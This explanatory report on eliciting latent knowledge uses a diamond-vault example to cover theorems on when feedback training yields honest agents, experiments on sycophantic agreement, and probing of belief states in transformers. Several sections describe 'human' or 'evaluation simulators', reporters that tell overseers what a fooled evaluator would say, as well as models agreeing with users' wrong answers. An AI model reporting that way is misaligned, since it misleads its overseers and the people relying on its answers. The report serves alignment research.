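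If Christiano and colleagues had to protect a diamond without a solution to this problem, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. One direct translator among ten reporters would be enough to stop *a*\*, but training would have to produce one.

### Honesty in a causal influence diagram

Friedl and colleagues ask when training on feedback can guarantee an honest agent. They state the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are causal Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions and utility. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before it chooses. The diagram has no probability table for this node because the agent supplies one, called its policy. The utility node represents the reward the agent receives in training.

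In the vault example, the reporter and the predictor together form the agent, and the decision is the agent's answer to whether the diamond is present. Arrows run into the decision from the action *a* and the video *V*. The node *E* is the owner's verdict, which also depends on *a* and *V*. The reward is 1 if the answer matches *E* and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the reward, because the owner can see into the room only through the camera.

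Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true diagram, which contains the real probabilities, from the agent's subjective diagram, which contains the probabilities it believes. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable in the subjective diagram, given what the agent observes. An answer *d* about the diamond is therefore honest if, for every other possible answer *d*′,

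$$P_{\text{subjective}}(D=d\mid a,V)\ \geq\ P_{\text{subjective}}(D=d'\mid a,V)$$

An honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen whose reports are right 99% of the time. When the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but untruthful.

After *a*\*, with a diamond on the screen, the predictor's probability of theft is about 0.95, so the honest answer is that the diamond is gone. This answer is false in about one such run in twenty. The human simulator answers that the diamond is present, which is dishonest even when it is true. After the routine action *a*₀, the human simulator's answers are honest.

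The definition ignores how confident the agent is. If another plan had a 40% chance of theft, an honest agent would still say that the diamond is present, and an owner who wanted the risk below 1% would get no warning. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question can also ask for a probability, and that honesty would then need a different definition. They define honesty by the agent's best guess because it is conceptually clearer and because today's language models mostly state facts in ordinary sentences.

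### The theorems

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every way the environment's probabilities might shift. The agent is *robustly capable* if each of those policies earns the highest expected reward available. For example, a weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed must stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from its other measurements.

Theorem 4.1 applies when the agent's observations settle the answer, meaning that one value has probability 1 in the true diagram. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's best guess is then always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that an agent with near-optimal policies must have a subjective diagram close to the true one. If the true diagram gives the right answer probability 1, a close enough subjective diagram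 gives it more than one half, which makes it the best guess.

The vault does not meet this condition, because when the screen shows a diamond after *a*\*, there is a 5% chance that the real one is safe. Rewarding true answers would still encourage honesty. If an infallible inspector graded the answers, "gone" would score 0.95 on average in this situation and "present" 0.05, so the best guess would also score highest. But the owner has no such inspector and must grade the answers by the video.

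Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the training data include *a*\* and the owner always judges the diamond present after seeing it on the screen. "Present" then earns 1 every time and "gone" earns nothing. By the theorem, every robustly capable agent trained this way is dishonest and is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would give. Friedl and colleagues use this name for the human simulator because the evaluator need not be human.

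Random errors do less damage. An owner who knew the truth but pressed the wrong button one time in ten would record the diamond as gone with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. An agent rewarded for matching that record would still do best to say "gone".

The theorem is also about agents that get the greatest possible reward, which real training may not reach. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors.

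Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Suppose the owner trains the agent only on *a*₀. The owner's best guess then always agrees with the predictor's, so the evaluator counts as faultless, even though about one in nine thousand diamonds on the screen conceals a theft. During training, an agent that aims to give the most probable answer behaves exactly like an evaluation simulator, which aims to match the owner. With *a*\* and a diamond on the screen, the two agents give opposite answers. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore output the evaluation simulator.

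ARC's original counterexample had the same structure. The theorem extends the counterexample to any environment of this kind and any evaluator with a blind spot outside the training conditions. A developer who has checked every training label and found no errors still has no guarantee that the agent is honest.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

The result depends heavily on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either of them. If we assume a strategy is indifferent between all robustly capable agents, the proof only has to show that at least one of them is dishonest, and it does. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a dishonest agent. It would apply even to a strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000, as long as the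 developers could not rule out getting the dishonest one.

Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract, saying that no strategy that relies on feedback and "depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof does not quite show this, because gradient descent may reliably favour one of two agents that behave identically in training, for instance because it is simpler. Developers who knew that it did could train on behaviour alone without being indifferent in the theorem's sense, but the theorem would still apply if they only hoped that it did.

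It also does not rule out methods that use the agent's internal structure. ARC's penalties depend on how long a reporter's description is, how much it computes or which nodes it reads, so they can treat two reporters differently even when both give the same answers. Showing that such a penalty fails requires a counterexample to that penalty, of the kind ARC tried to provide. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest that feedback could come from interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a network.

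The theorems assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This leaves out the problem that made imitative generalization fail. The assumption does little to weaken the impossibility result, since an agent with unfamiliar concepts is unlikely to be easier to train for honesty. It matters more for the positive result, Theorem 4.1. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in one's own model.

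Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also require that the agent's answer not influence the reward by changing the world. A reporter that answers questions about a fixed set of recordings meets this condition, but the condition fails if the reporter's answers determine which plans the vault carries out, because they then affect what the owner sees before grading it. The proof of Theorem 5.2 does not need this condition.

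### An experiment with labelled feedback

If capable agents learn to match their evaluator, developers might try to change which evaluator the agents match. Harris and colleagues attach to each training example a description of the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive. At deployment, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training. They present the method as a way to draw out latent knowledge, but their experiments test only part of that problem, because the models answer from text, with no separate predictor to read, and people can check the answers.

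In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Objecting to a wrong answer earned 1 point. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned *s* points, where *s* measured how easily the imagined evaluator was swayed and varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. If the values of *s* were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer also earned 1 point on average, so a model that didn't know *s* had nothing to gain by objecting. Harris and colleagues told one group of models the value of *s*, gave another group shuffled values, and told a third group nothing. They then tested the models with a label that none of them had seen in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

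| Training condition | Wrongly agreed with the user (false-positive rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs for each condition. The runs with correct labels varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points for accuracy. Six of those nine learned to follow the label, while the other three kept the original model's tendency to agree. The original model had an accuracy of 52.6%, so the six successful runs improved on it considerably. However, the test was fairly easy, because objecting to a wrong answer already earned more reward than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1 in training. The models had therefore been trained towards honesty under the stricter labels and only had to extend that behaviour.

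The other experiment used political writing, where the aim was balance instead of truth. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses written from four slanted points of view, two progressive and two conservative, and then asked for an unbiased response. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, the models trained with correct labels were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for those trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels undid a little under half of the harm from the slanted training data. An AI model graded the responses, and a closely related model had written the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as evidence only of the effect's direction.

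Both experiments suggest that describing the evaluator can reduce the damage from learnable mistakes, the case covered by Theorem 5.1. In the vault, the owner would have to ask for the verdict of an evaluator whom no camera could fool. A reporter could work out that verdict from the predictor's node for the diamond. It could instead work out what people imagine a very careful evaluator would say after checking the lens and watching the video twice. The two verdicts would be the same on every case that people had been able to label correctly.

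## Does a system's behaviour show that it contains such a network, and which one?

The predictor discussed so far foresees the theft. A developer who sees only a system's forecasts can't be sure that the system foresees a theft, because a much simpler model can make the same forecasts.

A simpler network has only two nodes, the action *a* and the video *V*, with an arrow from *a* to *V*. Its table gives a diamond on the screen a probability of 0.9001 after the routine action *a*₀ and 0.9905 after the unusual action *a*\*. It forecasts the video exactly as well as the five-node network for both actions. But it has no node for the diamond, the robbers or the tampering, so it contains no belief about them that a reporter could translate.

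Suppose the developer somehow knew that the system used all five nodes. The forecast would still not reveal the numbers in its tables. Write *r* for the probability of a robbery under *a*\*, and *k* for the probability of tampering if there is a robbery. The screen shows no diamond only when a robbery happens and the camera stays intact, so the forecast fixes only a product:

$$r(1-k)=0.0095$$

The predictor's own values, *r* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.99, satisfy this equation, but so do *r* = 0.0095 and *k* = 0, as in the well-locked vault described earlier. Given a diamond on the screen, the probability of theft is (*r* − 0.0095)/0.9905, which rises from 0 to 1 as *r* rises from 0.0095 to 1. The forecast for *a*\* is therefore compatible with every possible answer to the owner's question.

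Forecasts for more plans narrow the range. If a plan affects the robbers exactly as *a*\* does but leaves the camera sealed, the screen shows no diamond with probability *r*. A five-node predictor that is right about both plans must therefore have the right *r*, and hence the right *k*. The two-node network can also match this forecast, but it needs a third row in its table. If a plan can combine any of 1,000 settings for the locks with any of 1,000 settings for the camera, the two-node network needs a million rows. A network with separate nodes for robbery and tampering may need only 2,000 numbers, one for each setting. A system that forecasts well for combinations that were not in its training data has probably learned something like those 2,000 numbers, though good forecasts don't prove it.

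### Same data, different arrows

Even complete knowledge of the joint distribution may not determine which way an arrow points. The arrow in the earlier example ran from flu to fever, but it can run from fever to flu if the tables change too: 6.4% of patients have a fever, and 70% of those have flu, as do about 0.5% of the rest. The joint distribution is the same, so observing patients cannot by itself distinguish the two networks, however much data we collect.

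Statisticians call two graphs Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences between variables, so data collected without intervening cannot tell them apart. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders. A collider is a node with arrows coming in from two nodes that are not themselves joined. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C are equivalent, but A → B ← C is equivalent to neither, because it has a collider at B.

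The direction of an arrow matters once someone intervenes. In a causal network, setting a variable removes that variable's table from the product and leaves the others unchanged. If flu causes fever, a drug that prevents fever leaves the flu rate at 5%, whereas if fever caused flu, the same drug would cut the rate to about 0.5%.

The vault network also has an equivalent partner in which the arrow runs from tampering to robbery, so that robbers come because somebody has already rigged the camera. Under *a*\*, tampering has a probability of 0.9405 in this network. A robbery is certain if there is tampering and has a probability of about 0.16 if there is none. The two networks give the same forecasts and the same posterior for the diamond, so an owner who only wants to know whether it is gone needn't care which one the predictor uses. Their predictions differ for what would happen if someone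 altered the vault. The table gives the probability that the screen shows a diamond after *a*\*.

| Change to the vault | Five-node network | Same nodes, arrow reversed | Two-node network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9905 |
| Camera sealed against tampering | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.9905 |
| Robbery prevented | 1 | 1 | 0.9905 |
| Robbery certain | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.9905 |

The two-node network has no table that these changes could replace, so its forecast does not change. A developer who could make the changes would soon know which network was right by comparing each network's forecast with the results.

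### Same data, different variables

With hidden variables, the data may not even determine what the nodes stand for. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a theorem about this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), which examines methods for recovering the separate factors behind unlabelled images. Suppose two or more independent, continuous hidden factors together generate the data. Then infinitely many transformations mix these factors into new variables with the same joint distribution, even though each new variable depends on every old one. Each transformation can be undone, so a model built on the new variables generates exactly the same data.

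For example, let *z*₁ be the brightness of a room and *z*₂ the angle of a camera, each measured so that it follows a standard bell curve, and let the two be independent. Now define

$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These variables are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A system that has learned *u* and *v* can reproduce every image, but neither variable is the brightness. For other distributions, the proof is to stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the factors as here, and then reverse the stretching.

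The theorem applies when a learner has only the data and nothing restricts how the factors produce the images. Labels, experiments or a suitable restriction can remove the ambiguity. In this example, the developer could turn up the lights and see which learned variables change. Both *u* and *v* would change, whereas in a system with a separate variable for brightness, only that variable would.

### What an agent must learn to cope with change

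A system that acts well in many circumstances reveals more about its internal model than one that only forecasts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This result is close to a claim often attributed to a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that the 1970 theorem establishes only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and such a function could be trivial.

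Their setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The changes are interventions that fix a variable at some value or relabel its values in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, as when every object in an image moves ten pixels to the left. Changes can also be random mixtures of these interventions, and they can affect variables that the agent never observes. The agent learns what has changed and must choose well immediately, without retraining. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best available.

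The theorem states that if an agent has no regret, its policies under all these changes determine the arrows and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. If the agent has a small regret δ, an observer can still recover an approximate network, but weak arrows may be missing and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

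Intuitively, according to the post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an agent that can control the utility despite all sorts of disturbances must have learned how the utility's parents affect it. To cope with disturbances to those parents, it must also have learned about their parents, and so on upstream.

The proof turns this into a procedure for finding where the agent is indifferent between two choices. Suppose an agent must bet on whether the diamond is gone after *a*\*, without seeing the video, and earns 1 for a correct bet. An observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks theft is if the camera is sealed. The observer tells the agent that, with probability *q*, the camera will be sealed and nothing else will be changed. Otherwise, guards will keep the diamond safe. In the five-node network, the chance of theft is then 0.95*q*, so the best bet changes from "present"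 to "gone" when *q* passes 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The observer can calculate the 0.95 from the value of *q* at which the agent's bet changes.

With the arrow reversed, the chance of theft is only 0.16*q*, and the agent never bets on "gone". The observer then replaces the guards with a certain theft. The chance of theft becomes 1 − 0.84*q*, and the bet changes at about 0.60. The switching points therefore distinguish two networks that no passive data could. The observer can recover every table by repeating the procedure for one variable at a time, with the others held fixed. This also recovers the arrows, because one variable is a parent of another if changing it alone changes the other's probabilities.

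In a simulation with 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes/no variables, Richens and Everitt recovered the arrows and probabilities in this way and measured how the errors varied with the agent's regret. The theorem covers almost all environments of the kind it describes, except finely tuned ones, such as those with a variable that affects how widely an outcome varies but never its average. The vault's tables of zeros and ones are also special, so the betting example illustrates the method but does not apply the theorem.

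The result is consistent with Markov equivalence because an agent can't learn what its training data do not determine. Suppose the data consist only of passive observations of two variables, and nothing else is known about how the variables arise. The data then do not determine the direction of the arrow between them, so no training method can guarantee good decisions under every change the theorem covers. An agent that does make good decisions under all these changes must have had further information, such as experimental results, data from altered environments or correct assumptions.

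The theorem requires that the best policy depend on the environment's probabilities. If the vault's owner grades answers by a fixed rule that uses only the action and the video, an evaluation simulator that receives both earns full reward in every environment without learning anything about theft, so the theorem does not apply.

The other condition is that the agent's decision must not influence anything in the environment that affects the utility. Classifying a fixed set of recordings meets this condition, but running a vault does not. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove without this condition that agents able to adapt must have learned the causal model. They also give an algorithm for extracting the model that can use causal knowledge the observer already has. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*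 (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which changes lane occupancy and so the behaviour of other drivers. Such effects are normal for systems that act in the world, so the theorem covers many more systems without the condition.

### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal instead. The environment has finitely many states. Each action leads to a next state with probabilities that never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

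The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, the theorem guarantees that an observer can compute an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose it can run the vault 100 times with *a*\*, and everyone can see where the diamond ends up. Before the first run, it must commit to the goal that thieves take the diamond in at most *r* runs or to the goal that they take it in more than *r*. For small *r*, an optimal agent chooses "more than *r*". If the probability of theft is 0.95, it switches at *r* = 95, the median number of thefts, and the observer concludes that the probability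 is about 95 in 100. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.075 when an outcome has a probability of one half. Under the routine action, the combination of robbery and tampering has a probability of 0.0001, and the bound allows an error of about 0.0015, fifteen times that probability. So an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the two can occur together. The bound shrinks to 0.0001 only at a depth of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn some low-probability transitions, which may be the ones a safety engineer most wants to know about.

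A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve in the next step. The choices of such an agent give no information about the transition probabilities. The proof constructs an agent whose choices are optimal whatever those probabilities are. The main result therefore requires agents that plan over several steps.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell at about the rate the theorem gives as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in a small environment.

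How well an agent pursues varied goals can reveal less about what it knows than how well it adapts to varied environments. If a state consists of two variables *X* and *Y* that change together, an agent can plan for any goal once it knows how likely each combination of their values is to follow each action. It doesn't need to know whether *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*, because the same transition probabilities usually fit both. It would need to know this to cope with direct interference with *X*. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

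### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent always sees the full state of the environment, but the SmartVault's predictor sees only a camera feed. Richens and colleagues say they do not know what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive only observations and to agents that choose at random. The agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate. Otherwise it could choose between the two goals by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Under that condition, an observer can recover the transition probabilities between hidden states, and the error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

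This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive, but explains that the agent has unlimited time, so after its first choice it can move at random and will eventually reach the right state as often as the goal requires. Its only real decision comes at the start, when it must judge which of the two goals is more likely to succeed, and this depends on the hidden transition probability. The agent may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

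He also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not choose at random. An observer can let the agent choose between two goals: an outcome occurs in every run of one series, or it occurs in no run of another. In the vault, an agent could choose between a theft in each of *m* runs and a single run without a theft. If the probability of theft is 0.95, the first goal succeeds with probability 0.95 to the power *m* and the second with probability 0.05. An optimal agent prefers the first goal up to *m* = 58 and the second from *m* = 59. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability of theft is between 0.949 and 0.951.

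All of these goals refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals refer only to observations, and he leaves open which transitions an observer could still recover. In the vault, an agent needs the figure 0.95 to choose between goals about the number of thefts. It needs only 0.9905, which the two-node network already contains, to choose between goals about how often the screen shows a diamond. An owner who sees the room only through the camera can't check whether the agent achieves goals about thefts, except in trials where somebody opens the vault and looks. The extension therefore covers hidden variables, but only for an agent whose competence the owner would find hard to train or verify.

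### How much one environment reveals

The theorems so far assume that an observer knows how the agent would behave under many changes or goals. Often the only evidence is its behaviour in one environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer can use that evidence to predict the agent's choices elsewhere. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed environment.

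Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The agent is about to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match all the existing data and recommend opposite treatments for the new patients. Working through their equations gives these rates of good outcomes:

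| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

An observer would have seen the agent prefer treatment 1. If its beliefs follow model B, it will switch to treatment 0 for the new patients. The observer could not have predicted this choice from the agent's past behaviour, even knowing everything about its competence in the old environment.

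The record still carries some information. In this example, treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 for the new patients must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without any data it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can be sure that the agent will reject some decision. For a yes/no outcome, and with no other information about the patient, the condition for rejecting decision *d*\* in favour of *d* when a variable *Z* is fixed at *z* comes down to

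$$P_d(Y=1,Z=z)+P_{d^*}(Y=0,Z=z)>1$$

Here *Y* = 1 is a good outcome, and the subscript gives the decision taken. For the medical AI, the left-hand side is 0.6 for rejecting treatment 0 and 0.2 for rejecting treatment 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Only 40% of the existing patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, so neither sum could have exceeded 0.8, whatever the results. An observer can make a firm prediction only if the new condition was already common in the old data.

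Watching the agent in more environments tightens the bounds, in line with the theorems that use many interventions. If the agent knows that some variable will behave differently but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Behaviour also can't show whether the agent regards its decisions as fair, if a fair decision is one that would have given the person the same outcome had they belonged to another group. By the same reasoning, an owner who plans to seal the camera can't tell from past forecasts for *a*\* whether the predictor expects a 95% or a 16% chance of theft afterwards.

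### Is there a model inside the system?

None of these results locates a model inside a system. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer could use the policy to answer any question they could answer with the causal model. Because the argument uses only what the agent does, it would apply equally to a lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and every history. The table would have no nodes for theft or tampering, but an observer could still compute their probabilities from it.

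No real system could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, by Cifuentes's count. A working agent must therefore produce its choices from something far more compact. The theorems do not establish what that compact form is, though a world model is an obvious candidate. Richens and colleagues reason that a neural network's activations determine its policy, so the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in some form. They do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows in any deeper sense. ARC's criteria for knowledge require more than such an encoding. The system must have a particular feature that tracks the fact and improves its predictions, and finding that feature requires looking at the activations.

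An agent's competence also needs to be distinguished from its beliefs. Older work in decision theory, including Leonard Savage's, shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs and desires. Those beliefs may be false, and an observer could even ascribe beliefs and desires to a policy that picks actions at random. The theorem about goals avoids this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds, and it recovers the true environment. Richens and colleagues also give a version for beliefs. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This suits ELK better, since the owner wants to know what the predictor believes, but this version assumes that the agent has a model instead of proving it.

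Both groups hope that people will be able to extract world models from capable agents and use them for safety. If that worked for the vault, the owner could calculate the 95% probability of theft from the recovered tables and the forecast video, and would not need an honest reporter.

To do this, though, the owner would have to tell the agent about each goal or change in terms of the right variables. Richens and Everitt's procedure starts from a known list of variables and a known utility function. An owner who has never thought of a certain kind of attack can't ask the agent to bet on it, so the procedure would recover tables only for variables already on the owner's list. The agent must also pursue the stated goals as well as it can. An agent trained on human verdicts might instead bet on what people would later say had happened. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues implies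 that training on those verdicts can't rule this out, even for an agent whose model of the vault is perfect.

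## What do experiments find inside trained neural networks?

A developer who wants to tell whether a system contains a model of the world or is just a lookup table has to examine its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. This is easier when the developer knows what to look for, so researchers have trained small networks on data from artificial processes, for which they can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe after each observation. Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models.

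### How the test works

Experimenters choose a process with hidden variables and use it to generate sequences of symbols, called tokens. They train a network to predict the next token without showing it the hidden variables. For each sequence, they calculate the exact posterior over those variables. Then they fit a probe, a simple formula that tries to compute the posterior from the network's activations, and test it on sequences they did not use for fitting. If the probe works, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To check, the experimenters replace the activations that represent one posterior with those that represent another. If the network relies on them, its prediction should change to match the new posterior.

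Most of these experiments use hidden Markov models. Such a model is a Bayesian network that repeats one pattern at every time step: the current hidden state sets the probabilities for the next token and the next hidden state. The posterior over the hidden state, given all the tokens so far, is the belief state. Write *b*ᵢ for the probability that the process is in state *i*, and *T*ᵢⱼ(*x*) for the probability that a process in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. After token *x*, the new belief is

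$$b'_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,T_{ij}(x)}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T_{ik}(x)}$$

The numerator adds up all the ways of emitting *x* and ending in state *j*. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or a 1 at random, and starts again. The observer doesn't know at which step the sequence began. Working through the formula gives these beliefs:

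| Tokens so far | Next step emits 0 | Next step emits 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The forecast for the next token is the same in all three rows, but the belief states and the forecasts for the token after that differ. A good predictor has to represent these cases differently internally even while its output is identical, which is a very small example of latent knowledge.

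### What should count as a belief

A pattern in a network's activations can match a fact without being a belief about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for counting a representation in a large language model (LLM) as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

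Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. If a model has beliefs at all, true ones should help to explain why it performs well. But researchers can only test accuracy on questions with settled answers, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most scientists. The vault example has the same problem. In 9,999 out of 10,000 runs with the routine action *a*₀, the screen correctly shows whether there is a diamond, so a probe that reads what the screen will show would seem to detect the diamond almost perfectly. After the unusual action *a*\*, the same probe would be right in only about 6% of runs.

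Coherence means that the readings roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and that they don't change when a sentence is reworded. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because what most people in some group believe may be about as coherent as the truth. A human simulator would pass it easily, since all its answers come from a single network, the owner's.

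Uniformity means the same probe works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs about a subject without labelled examples from it. The vault's owner would rely on uniformity when applying a probe fitted on *a*₀ to *a*\*.

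The fourth standard, use, requires that the model rely on the representation as a belief when it works out what to say. Researchers test this by altering the activations. Such a test could mislead in the vault, because the screen shows a diamond if the real one is there or if someone has tampered with the camera. Suppose experimenters change the predictor's activations from "diamond gone" to "diamond present". The forecast of what the screen will show changes if the camera is intact but not if it is rigged, so the diamond's node appears to do nothing in exactly the cases the owner cares about. The experimenters would have to establish use on ordinary cases and rely on uniformity for the rest.

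ARC's criteria for knowledge require a feature that tracks the fact and lowers the loss. They largely overlap with the accuracy and use requirements, but don't include coherence or uniformity.

### Belief states in a transformer

In 2024, Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in transformers trained on two artificial processes. For each token it reads, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three kinds of token. A belief about which state the process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that arise from Mess3 sequences form an intricate fractal inside this triangle. Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues found a two-dimensional plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream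 where the activations formed the same fractal, with each sequence close to its correct place.

The fractal appeared gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not explain it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also produced the fractal on the other 80%. When the correct beliefs were shuffled among the sequences, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle, so the method does not find a fractal in just any data.

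The second process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The network still represented those states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), but not the distances between next-token forecasts (*R*² = 0.31). The regression found the whole pattern only in the activations of all layers together, so an examiner who checked only the last layer would have missed it.

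A predictor needs to keep such distinctions only if they may affect a later forecast. If two histories give the same probabilities for everything the predictor will ever observe, even an ideal predictor can treat them as one. In the vault, a fake screen that might rip next week gives the predictor a reason to track the diamond. But if someone rigs the camera so well that no future footage will depend on the diamond, the predictor has no such reason under the theory. It might still represent the theft as a step in working out whether there will be tampering, but it wouldn't have to.

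The 2024 experiments only decoded beliefs, and Shai and colleagues wrote that they had not directly tested whether the network used them for Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how a transformer trained on Mess3 arrives at these beliefs. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, adds up weighted contributions from different positions. The result is also a fractal, but its shape is markedly different from that of the correct beliefs, which only the final activations match. So a network can reach the right posterior without applying the update formula one token at a time.

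Other experiments compare a network's forecasts directly with exact posteriors, in tasks too large to memorize. In one, a hidden rule pairs each of ten items with a partner, which allows 10! (about 3.6 million) possible rules. After six pairs, a new item's partner must be one of the remaining four, so an ideal observer gives each a probability of 1/4, which is two bits of uncertainty. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact posterior, both on this task and when tracking a hidden Markov model. A companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), summarizes the results with looser bounds, putting errors below 0.1 bits for the pairing task and below 0.05 bits for the hidden Markov model.

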